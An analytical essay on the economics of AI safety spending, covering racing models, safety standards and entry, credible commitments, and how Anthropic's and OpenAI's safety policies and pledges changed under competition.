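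The working-paper version, *The 'Fundamental Transformation' Reconsidered*, adds a small model in which a seller can lower its unit cost by i if it invests i². Let A be the highest price any buyer would pay minus the unit cost before investment. A seller with no rival invests enough to lower its unit cost by A/3. A seller that shares the market with an equal rival invests only enough to lower it by 2A/7, because it sells less and so gains less from each reduction in cost. If A is 6, the reductions are 2 and about 1.7.

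If entering costs 2, a rival would still enter against a seller that had invested 2. The seller would have to invest about 2.8 to keep the rival out, but it would then earn about 11.5 instead of 3.7. The risk is then that the seller invests too much, rather than too little. Nicita and Vatiero conclude that legal safeguards such as penalties for breach are useful when the investor faces a competitive market, but wasteful when the investment already deters entry. They acknowledge that the excluded firm might have been the more efficient one.

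Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War fits the competitive case. The company's long security vetting might have deterred a small newcomer, but the department could turn to other large suppliers. The investment therefore gave Anthropic little of the protection that Nicita and Vatiero describe.

### Cheaper approvals and more releases

An evaluation system that makes each further approval cheaper may be the closest equivalent in safety work to the factory capacity in Dixit's model. This comparison is an inference, since he did not model tests. Suppose evaluating a model by hand costs 8, and a developer pays 30 for an automated system that does it for 2. Once the 30 is sunk, the developer will release any model it expects to earn more than 2 before evaluation costs, whereas it previously needed more than 8. Rivals can foresee that it will answer their launches quickly, which makes those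 launches less attractive.

Better tests may or may not make outsiders safer, because the developer may also release more often. If a developer makes four releases a year, each with a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the yearly risk is about 8%. If better tests halve the risk of each release but the developer now makes ten, the yearly risk is nearly 10%. However, the extra releases might be minor updates that carry much less risk.

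Some safety spending, such as the running cost of monitoring, does not make the next release cheaper. OpenAI has said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which suggests that, at least there, new safety demands currently outweigh any savings from its existing infrastructure.

### Safety standards that keep entrants out

A safety rule can deter entry even if the incumbent builds no extra capacity. In the example with demand of 10 − Q, suppose a regulator requires each firm to spend 2.5 on tests before it sells anything. The entrant would then lose 0.5 instead of gaining 2, so it stays out. The incumbent also pays for the tests, but it earns 9 as a monopolist instead of 4 in competition, so it is 2.5 better off. If it already owns the tests, it gains the full 5.

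A developer that has invested heavily in a type of safety test therefore has a commercial reason to support a law that requires it. The law may still be good for the public, since an entrant that can't afford adequate tests might cause harm. But a developer's support for a law is weak evidence that the law is well designed.

### Safety standards that let entrants in

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) reaches the opposite result by assuming that the incumbent faces a stricter standard than the entrant. A large company has more users to uncover its model's faults and attracts more attention from regulators, so an unsafe answer does more damage to its reputation. An entrant has less reputation to lose and can concentrate on performance.

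Their model represents AI training as linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to examples. Each input has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. Each company decides what share of its training examples to label with each kind of answer. It aims for the best performance that keeps its safety violations below a limit. The entrant succeeds if it performs at least as well as the incumbent.

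Even an incumbent with infinite data is then vulnerable. Its performance loss is

G = (√L − √τ)²

where L measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are and τ is the largest safety violation the incumbent can afford. An entrant with no safety limit needs an amount of data roughly proportional to G^(−1/ν), where ν describes how quickly more data improves a model. Jagadeesan and colleagues use 0.34, an estimate for language models.

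Suppose L is 1 and the incumbent's limit tightens from 0.64 to 0.36. The share of examples the incumbent can label for performance falls from 80% to 60%, G rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and the entrant needs about 1/59 as much data as before. If the incumbent's data is finite, there is a middle range in which a tenfold increase in that data raises the amount the entrant needs by a factor of only about 5.6. Against a small incumbent, the entrant has no real advantage and needs about as much data as the incumbent has.

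The entrant's advantage shrinks if it also has a safety limit. When the two companies' limits are close, halving the difference between them multiplies the data the entrant needs by roughly 8 to 15. The advantage is also smaller when safe answers and useful answers are more alike. This is probably true of much alignment training, which makes a model both safer and better at following instructions.

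This result differs from the testing example because of who has to meet the standard. A fixed cost that every company must pay favours the incumbent, which can spread it over more sales or may have paid it already, whereas a limit that applies mainly to large, well-known companies favours the entrant. Neither effect requires the incumbent to have made sunk investments in safety. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, both companies choose their mix of training examples from scratch, so the incumbent's disadvantage comes from the stricter limit it faces now.

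### Safety research that rivals can use

A developer that publishes a safety technique also helps competitors who paid nothing for it. Suppose two firms share a market where the price is 10 − Q and Q is their total output. Each has a unit cost of 4 and earns a profit of 4. One of them can spend 2 to develop a method that prevents costly errors and cuts the unit cost to 3. If it keeps the method secret, its profit before that expense rises to about 7.1, so the investment is worthwhile. If it publishes the method, each firm earns about 5.4 before the expense. The developer's gain of 1.4 doesn't cover the 2 it spent, even though the firms together gain 2.9.

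Redwood Research notes that capability advances spread between AI companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. Safety techniques presumably spread the same way. A developer that expects a safety technique to leak within months has less reason to invest in it, but also loses less by publishing it.

The example assumes that safety lowers costs. A technique that only protects outsiders wouldn't help a rival win customers, so publishing it would barely hurt the developer's competitive position. But the developer would have had little commercial reason to create it. This may be part of why companies publish some safety work and keep other findings private. Anthropic, for instance, said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid speeding up its rivals.

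### The first racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is an early formal model of how competition can reduce safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

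A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level and each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the benefit of the cut is se/μ per unit. Its cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which is 1/n per unit. The two balance at

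s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this is above 1. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
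| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk until the risk reaches its maximum. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Surprisingly, the modeled race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by taking many precautions. This counts against proposals that developers should reveal how fast they are progressing, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

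The model leaves out sunk safety spending. Each team chooses its safety level during the race, with no tools left over from earlier work, and more safety slows it down. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, which poorly fits an industry where several companies keep releasing new models.

### Choosing when to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which two firms choose when to release their AI systems. The systems improve with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Better systems are worth more to customers and do less harm. The first firm to release gets more than half the market. Both firms prefer earlier profits to later ones and ignore the harm to society.

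In Qi's numerical example, a model released at time t has a quality of 1 − e^(−t). Its value to customers equals its quality, and its harm equals (1 − quality)². The first firm gets 70% of the market, and profits lose value at a rate of 10% per unit of time.

A firm without competitors would release at 2.40, when quality is 0.91. The best date for society is 2.64. With two firms, the first release comes at 0.38, when quality is about 0.32. Releasing first at that date earns about 0.21, the same as letting the rival go first and waiting until 2.40. At any later date, leading would be better than following, so each firm would try to release just before the other until the first release was back at 0.38.

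Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the example doesn't support this. If they released together, they would split the market and earn about 0.15 each, so either would do better to wait until 2.40 and earn 0.21. The argument for a premature first release still holds, but the second model should come much later and do less harm.

This also weakens the paper's explanation of why releases cluster. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about two weeks. They might have done so because they had finished models ready and wanted to answer a competitor, or because their development schedules were similar.

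More competitors make the first release even earlier. If two followers split the 30% left by the first firm, instead of one follower taking it all, the release date moves from 0.38 to about 0.17. Qi calls this a concentration paradox, because more competition makes releases less safe. This effect would give the public some reason to welcome barriers to entry, though the model leaves out the higher prices that usually come with them.

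A minimum quality standard can move both releases to the socially best date. A tax equal to the harm moves the first release only to 0.78, because the developer that releases first still gains more of the market.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse, but the proof doesn't establish this. Qi argues that if firms must stop development when they announce a model and then wait to release it, they will announce earlier and so release a less finished model. However, the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when firms announce. Firms should still finish at 0.38 and then release the same model later. A waiting period might backfire for other reasons, for instance if an early announcement itself won customers.

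Qi also leaves out past safety spending. The study is explicitly about when firms release rather than whether they invest in safety, and both firms start from the same point, with no tools already built.

### Would existing safety tools slow a race?

Small changes to the two racing models show what sunk safety tools might do. These extensions are inferences, not results from either paper.

If all teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already own tools that halve how much each precaution slows them down, the score that decides the winner becomes c − s/2. Cutting corners then gains a team half as much, so teams double their safety level to 2μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With five teams (n = 5), enmity e = 1, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

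Suppose both firms' tools double the speed at which quality improves in Qi's model. If the first release stayed at time 0.38, its quality would rise from 0.32 to 0.53. But the race makes the first release happen earlier, at about 0.22, when quality is only 0.36. The first release therefore gets about a fifth of the possible improvement, and the firm gives up the rest to reach the market sooner.

The difference is largely due to who bears the harm. A team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues loses everything if its own AI causes a disaster, so it responds to cheaper precautions by becoming safer. Firms in Qi's model care about quality because customers pay for it, and they don't consider harm to outsiders. A real developer is probably in between, since it would bear some but not all of the harm from a serious accident.

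Redwood Research's discussion of how developers trade safety against usefulness helps to show when past safety spending would make them more careful. Someone who wants a safer model can reduce the usefulness lost to each safety measure or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness for safety. Existing tools do the first. If they halve the slowdown from each measure, a developer that will accept a slowdown of up to 10% can use twice as many measures, while one that aims for a fixed safety standard that used to slow it by 10% can work faster at the same level of safety.

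Redwood Research describes one kind of developer that wants to be careful but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Making such a developer more capable can lead it to invest more in safety, because reducing risk becomes more valuable to it than further progress. However, the effect is weaker than it first seems, because advances leak to competitors and shorten the lead that allows the developer to be cautious.

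Other developers act mainly because staff, regulators or the public push them to, so they have an incentive to choose whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces risk most. Redwood Research warns that the effort could go into "safety theater", measures that look reassuring but do little. In a race, a developer could gain twice from such a measure, first by appeasing its critics and then by supporting a law that makes rivals pay for it too.

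### A contract and a race compared

The table compares a supplier that has made an investment specific to one customer with a developer that has invested in safety while competing with other developers.

| | Contract between two parties | Race between developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can exploit the investment? | The customer, by demanding better terms | Rivals, by copying what they can; the investor, by using it to deter them |
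| Who is compensated? | The supplier, through a higher price or a cancellation payment | Usually no one, whether for sharing research or for waiting |
| What does ending the relation mean? | Both sides lose if each depends on the other | The developer that leaves loses, and its rivals gain |
| Which way does the investment push? | Towards keeping the customer, with too little investment if hold-up is likely | Towards faster releases if outsiders bear the harm, and towards caution if the developer does |

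The lack of compensation makes it hard for rivals to wait for each other. In Qi's example, two firms that both released at time 2.40 would earn about 0.36 each, compared with 0.21 from racing. But either could earn about 0.50 by releasing just before the other. A customer could use a contract penalty to discourage a similar betrayal by a supplier, but competing developers usually have no contract with each other.

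A developer also cannot easily punish a rival by leaving the market. Williamson discusses agreements that no court enforces, in which the only remedy for a broken promise is to end the relationship. This works if the party that broke the promise would lose something as a result. In the market with demand of 10 − Q, a firm that left in protest would give up its profit of 4 and raise its rival's profit from 4 to 9.

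## Whether safety spending binds a developer

Rival developers would find it easier to wait for each other if each could credibly promise to hold back an unsafe model. Spending on safety might support such a promise in two ways. It can reveal what a developer already intends, because a company that doesn't care about safety should be less willing to pay for it. It can also change what the developer will want to do later, by making the promise more expensive to break or cheaper to keep. Only the second effect still supports the promise if the developer's intentions change.

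### Hostages

Williamson uses the word "hostage" for something a party would lose by breaking its promise. The name comes from rulers who sent relatives to live at a rival's court as security for a treaty. In *Credible Commitments*, he notes that before a deal is made, hostages can screen out partners who don't mean to keep it, since those partners would expect to lose the hostage. After the deal, they can also give whoever posted one a reason to keep it.

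A good hostage is one that the giver values highly and the holder values little, because a holder who would profit from a broken promise has a reason to provoke one. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally does better to send the less beautiful one, because the other side is less tempted to keep her.

Suppose breaking a promise would earn a developer g, outsiders would detect the breach with probability p, and the developer would then lose H. It has a financial reason to keep the promise if

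pH > g

If g is 40 and p is 0.8, H must be more than 50. H includes only the value that depends on keeping the promise, not the total the developer has spent on safety.

### The four costly signals

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in threats of war, which a government may make without meaning them. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two kinds of signal that could make a threat believable, tied hands and sunk costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs. The four kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does next. The AI examples in the table are inferences.

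| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Possible example for an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Money spent on a test laboratory |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit returned after the promised tests |
| Installment costs | Later | None | A contract to fund outside research for years |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

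Reducible costs include preparations that make a promise or threat easier to carry out. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but would lose less in a war. Quek gives the example of President Kennedy evacuating American personnel's families from the Guantanamo base during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI developer could similarly build up enough cash to survive a long delay, which would make its promise to delay more believable.

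Installment costs are a reliable signal only if the sender can't stop paying them. Quek points out that otherwise the sender may also need to tie its hands. Monitoring has this weakness because a developer can save the running cost by switching the monitors off.

### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each person was randomly shown one kind of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

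In the sunk-cost version, X had already paid the cost and could not recover it. In the tied-hands version, X would pay only if it backed down. In the installment version, X would pay over time whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had already paid and would get everything back only if it carried out the threat.

| Signal | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
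| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than one with no cost, but low costs of either kind did not. The believability rating rose from 4.00 to 4.35 for installment costs, which could easily be due to chance. Even low reducible costs made the threat more believable, and high ones raised the rating by 1.84 points, compared with 0.85 for high sunk costs.

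The reducible cost in this experiment closely resembles a hostage, because X loses a deposit if it backs down. People seem to have responded most to the signal that gave X a reason to follow through. But they also gave X credit for a large sunk cost, even though that cost did not affect its later choices. An audience may therefore trust a developer with an expensive safety programme more than the spending alone justifies.

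Participants judged imaginary countries and had nothing at stake. Quek also studied threats, whereas a safety framework contains promises of restraint. Ratings at zero cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, even though zero cost means the same thing in every version. The wording alone may therefore have changed the answers by more than a point, so comparisons within one kind of signal are safer than comparisons between kinds.

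### What a test laboratory can prove

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four signals to AI in a 2023 brief. The brief lists large investments in test and evaluation infrastructure under sunk costs, public commitments to test models under tied hands, and investments in more interpretable models under reducible costs.

How to classify a laboratory depends on the promise it supports. If a developer promises to test every model, owning a laboratory makes that promise cheaper to keep, so part of the laboratory's cost is reducible. If the developer promises to hold back any model that fails, the laboratory is mostly a sunk cost, because owning it gives the company no financial reason to act on the results.

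Suppose a safety laboratory costs 60 and building it would earn a developer 50 through greater trust from customers and regulators. A careful developer would gain another 30 by using its test results to fix its models, while a careless one would ignore them. The careful developer would gain 20 overall and the careless one would lose 10, so only the careful one builds, and outsiders can tell the two apart. A year later, a model worth 40 fails a test. The 60 is gone whether or not the developer releases the model, so having spent it gives the developer no reason to hold the model back.

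Safety spending can even fail to reveal which developer is careful. If being trusted would also let the careless developer make a risky release worth 40, it would gain 30 by building the laboratory, more than the careful developer would. Raising the laboratory's price wouldn't help, because the careless developer would pay up to 90 and the careful one at most 80.

Past spending restrains a developer when the future value of what it bought depends on the developer staying cautious. Suppose the laboratory's results will bring in 45 from customers who rely on them, and those customers would leave if the developer released a model that had failed. Releasing the model would bring in 40 but lose 45, leaving the developer 5 worse off. The prospect of losing the 45 restrains the developer, and would do so even if the laboratory had cost nothing. Most safety tools don't have this property; a filter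 on dangerous requests, for example, works just as well after its owner has broken a promise.

### When the stakes or the decision-makers change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those adversaries would be less tempted to start a preventive war. Two of the difficulties the paper describes for states also apply to AI developers.

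The power shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the promiser is much stronger. Sums that look large now may be trivial by then, and the audiences who would have punished a breach may no longer be able to. The type shift problem is that the promiser's aims can change, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want something else.

Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to showing restraint. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained state from avoiding a preventive war, so it would accept the same costs and wait. The careless developer in the laboratory example presents the same problem. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its promise. But they doubt that the deposit could be large enough, and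 there is little precedent for one.

The power shift is probably less severe for a company, which normally remains subject to courts and governments. But the gain from a breach can still grow larger than a fixed hostage. A guaranteed loss of 50 deters a developer from a breach worth 40, but not from one worth 400. The type shift may be worse, because control of a company can change quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to his return within five days, and most of its members then left.

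These limits matter less if a promise only has to be partly believed. Patell and Guest note that an adversary unsure of American intentions might need only a little reassurance to refrain from war. A developer undecided about racing might also need only modest evidence that its rival will wait.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) set out AI Safety Levels, each with security and safety measures for models of a certain degree of danger. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level before the measures for that level were in place. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. But it added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

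Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This is the cash reserve from the discussion of reducible costs, and it may have been the document's most direct way to make the pause believable. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July no longer includes that pledge.

Anthropic loosened the policy in steps. In October 2024 it revised the policy to extend the interval between rounds of evaluations from three months to six. It also reported a few small shortfalls from the first year, such as finishing one round three days late. The revision broadened the exception for rivals as well. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

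In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level for the first time. That month it also narrowed that level's security standard, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it did so because governments had acted slowly, one company could not achieve the highest level of security against state attackers, and the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results,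 and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

In the policy itself, the company mainly argues, as a firm in a racing model would, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

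In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewriting of the policy, says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A penalty that depends on a developer's own findings gives the developer a reason to avoid finding dangerous abilities. A penalty should work better if it depends on conduct that outsiders can check, such as whether the developer ran the promised tests.

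The current policy still has two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic seems to expect a situation between these two, in which some rivals are close to having such a model and are careless about safety. It has not promised to delay in that situation, though it remains free to do so.

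### The critics' replies

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements between developers harder. He gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes at length, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

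Karnofsky replies that he always saw the policy as a first attempt and that the company had reserved the right to revise it. Both accounts can be true. In 2023 a critic questioned when the company would pause, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered by pointing to the commitment in bold on the policy's second page. A reader could reasonably take that as a promise, even though the policy also included a procedure for changing it.

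In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry most that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their own promises without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

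The promise did constrain Anthropic a little. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a long and laborious year. The company then faced hostile headlines and lost the trust of some people who had defended it. But it evidently expected all this to hurt it less than keeping a promise to pause would. The episode also loosely fits the type shift problem. The person who led the revision had not worked at Anthropic when it made the promise, but he had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and, according to Habryka, has held a consistent view of them.

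### Which of Anthropic's promises survived

Anthropic's existing safeguards did not prevent the rewrite, but they may have influenced which promises the company retained. It still promises, whatever its rivals do, to maintain or improve its protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Those protections were already in place. It moved security against state attackers, which it had not built, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund likewise observe that Anthropic weakened only future protections, not existing ones.

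Anthropic made its promise before it invested in the filters. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks. Many departments then had to build the filters into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Once that work was done, Anthropic only had to maintain the filters to keep its promise.

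This looks like lock-in to a safeguard, but selection could produce the same pattern. Anthropic may have built the filters first because they were easier, in which case it might have been willing to promise them even before building any. A better test would be a safeguard that had become very expensive to run. If Anthropic kept it when a company without one would not build it, past investment would be the more likely explanation.

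Karnofsky describes a smaller effect that is easier to attribute to existing infrastructure. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on how its safeguards met the third safety level. Since then, staff who discuss loosening the filters have often said that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". They can say this only because Anthropic has already built the filters and described them. The current policy extends this practice by requiring Anthropic either to keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy changes.

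Existing safeguards may also have made the larger change, dropping the promise to pause, slightly easier, because Anthropic could point to protections that remained in place. Williams and Freund count those protections in its favour. On balance, the infrastructure seems to have made the filters harder to weaken but had little effect on the promise to pause.

### OpenAI's provision for rivals

OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

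These conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat, because a public announcement invites criticism. But OpenAI decides for itself whether they are met, so it mostly controls its own hostage. The condition that it stay more protective than its rival is also weaker than it may seem. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet that condition.

Existing infrastructure probably didn't affect how easily OpenAI could add the provision, since the company changed a rule and dismantled nothing. The infrastructure might matter if the company used the provision. Removing a working filter saves only its running cost and the business lost through false alarms, while cancelling an unbuilt one also saves the cost of building it. Future safeguards therefore look more vulnerable than existing ones, as they do at Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra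 shows that a company with such an escape clause doesn't always look for a way to use it.

### The 2023 pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share. In August 2024 Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the whole company, a looser target that is harder for outsiders to check.

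OpenAI pledged to provide computing power in installments, which it could stop providing. Because chips can also be used for products, it could reassign them in any month without wasting anything it had built for safety. The safety team's existing work did little to prevent this. The team's knowledge and tools were worth less without plenty of computing power, but whoever allocated the chips didn't necessarily bear that loss.

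OpenAI could have made the pledge harder to break by buying the computing time in advance and giving an independent body control over it. If OpenAI disbanded its own team, that body could have assigned the time to outside researchers. OpenAI could not then have taken the time back for its products, so it would have gained nothing by breaking its promise. This arrangement would also have protected the pledge against a change of leadership.

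### Legal duties and liability

A law can penalize a developer for breaking its published safety framework. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing power and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone puts very little at stake. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for providers of general-purpose models. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its level in the second quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $800 million, which is large enough to matter to the company.

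The California law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore binds a company only to its current promises. It may also discourage ambitious promises, because vague ones are harder to violate. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. But Karnofsky began pushing for the policy's 2026 rewrite months before the law passed, so the law doesn't seem to have caused it.

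Liability could turn safety tests into a kind of hostage that binds the developer, because a failed test can be used against it in court. Suppose a release would earn a developer 40 and has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 500. If a court would hold the developer responsible half the time, its expected liability is 25 and it releases the model. A record of a failed test might raise the chance of losing in court to 90% and the expected liability to 45, enough to stop the release. But a company that foresees this may prefer not to run the test, so liability for ignoring tests works best alongside a duty to carry them out.

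### Outside reviewers and shareholders

An outside reviewer can hold a developer's reputation hostage. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic regards external review as high-stakes because the reviewer sees sensitive information and can publicly criticise the company, which would struggle to respond without revealing private details. This concern is a good sign that the company has something to lose. Williamson's point about the king's daughters also applies to the reviewer. A reviewer that gained money or prominence from finding fault would be a poor holder of the hostage, and so would one that depended on the developer for its income.

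Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, must approve them. Review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a model above the very high capability threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Reviewers can embarrass the company but can't block a release, and the board can change the rules. Reviewers' access would be harder to withdraw if they published on a fixed schedule, because people would notice a missing report.

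Shareholders are less reliable at holding a company to its safety promises. After a public listing, a broken promise can lower the share price within hours, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But they can also punish a company for a pause that costs it revenue. A safety promise in the share-offering documents therefore binds the company only if breaking it would lower the share price by more than keeping it. Anthropic's legal duty to weigh the public interest is hard for the public to enforce because, under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of a listed company's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over it. A safety-minded investor could afford that stake, but the duty leaves directors a lot of discretion.

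Developers could also post hostages with each other. In Qi's example of two racing firms, if one firm waits, the other earns about 0.14 more by releasing just before its rival than by also waiting. A slightly larger deposit, which a firm would lose if it released early, would remove that incentive. The forfeited money should not go to the rival, because the rival would then profit from accusing the firm of a breach. An independent holder would need enough access to both companies to know what they had released, including internal releases to their own staff. The deposit would also have to grow with the value of winning.
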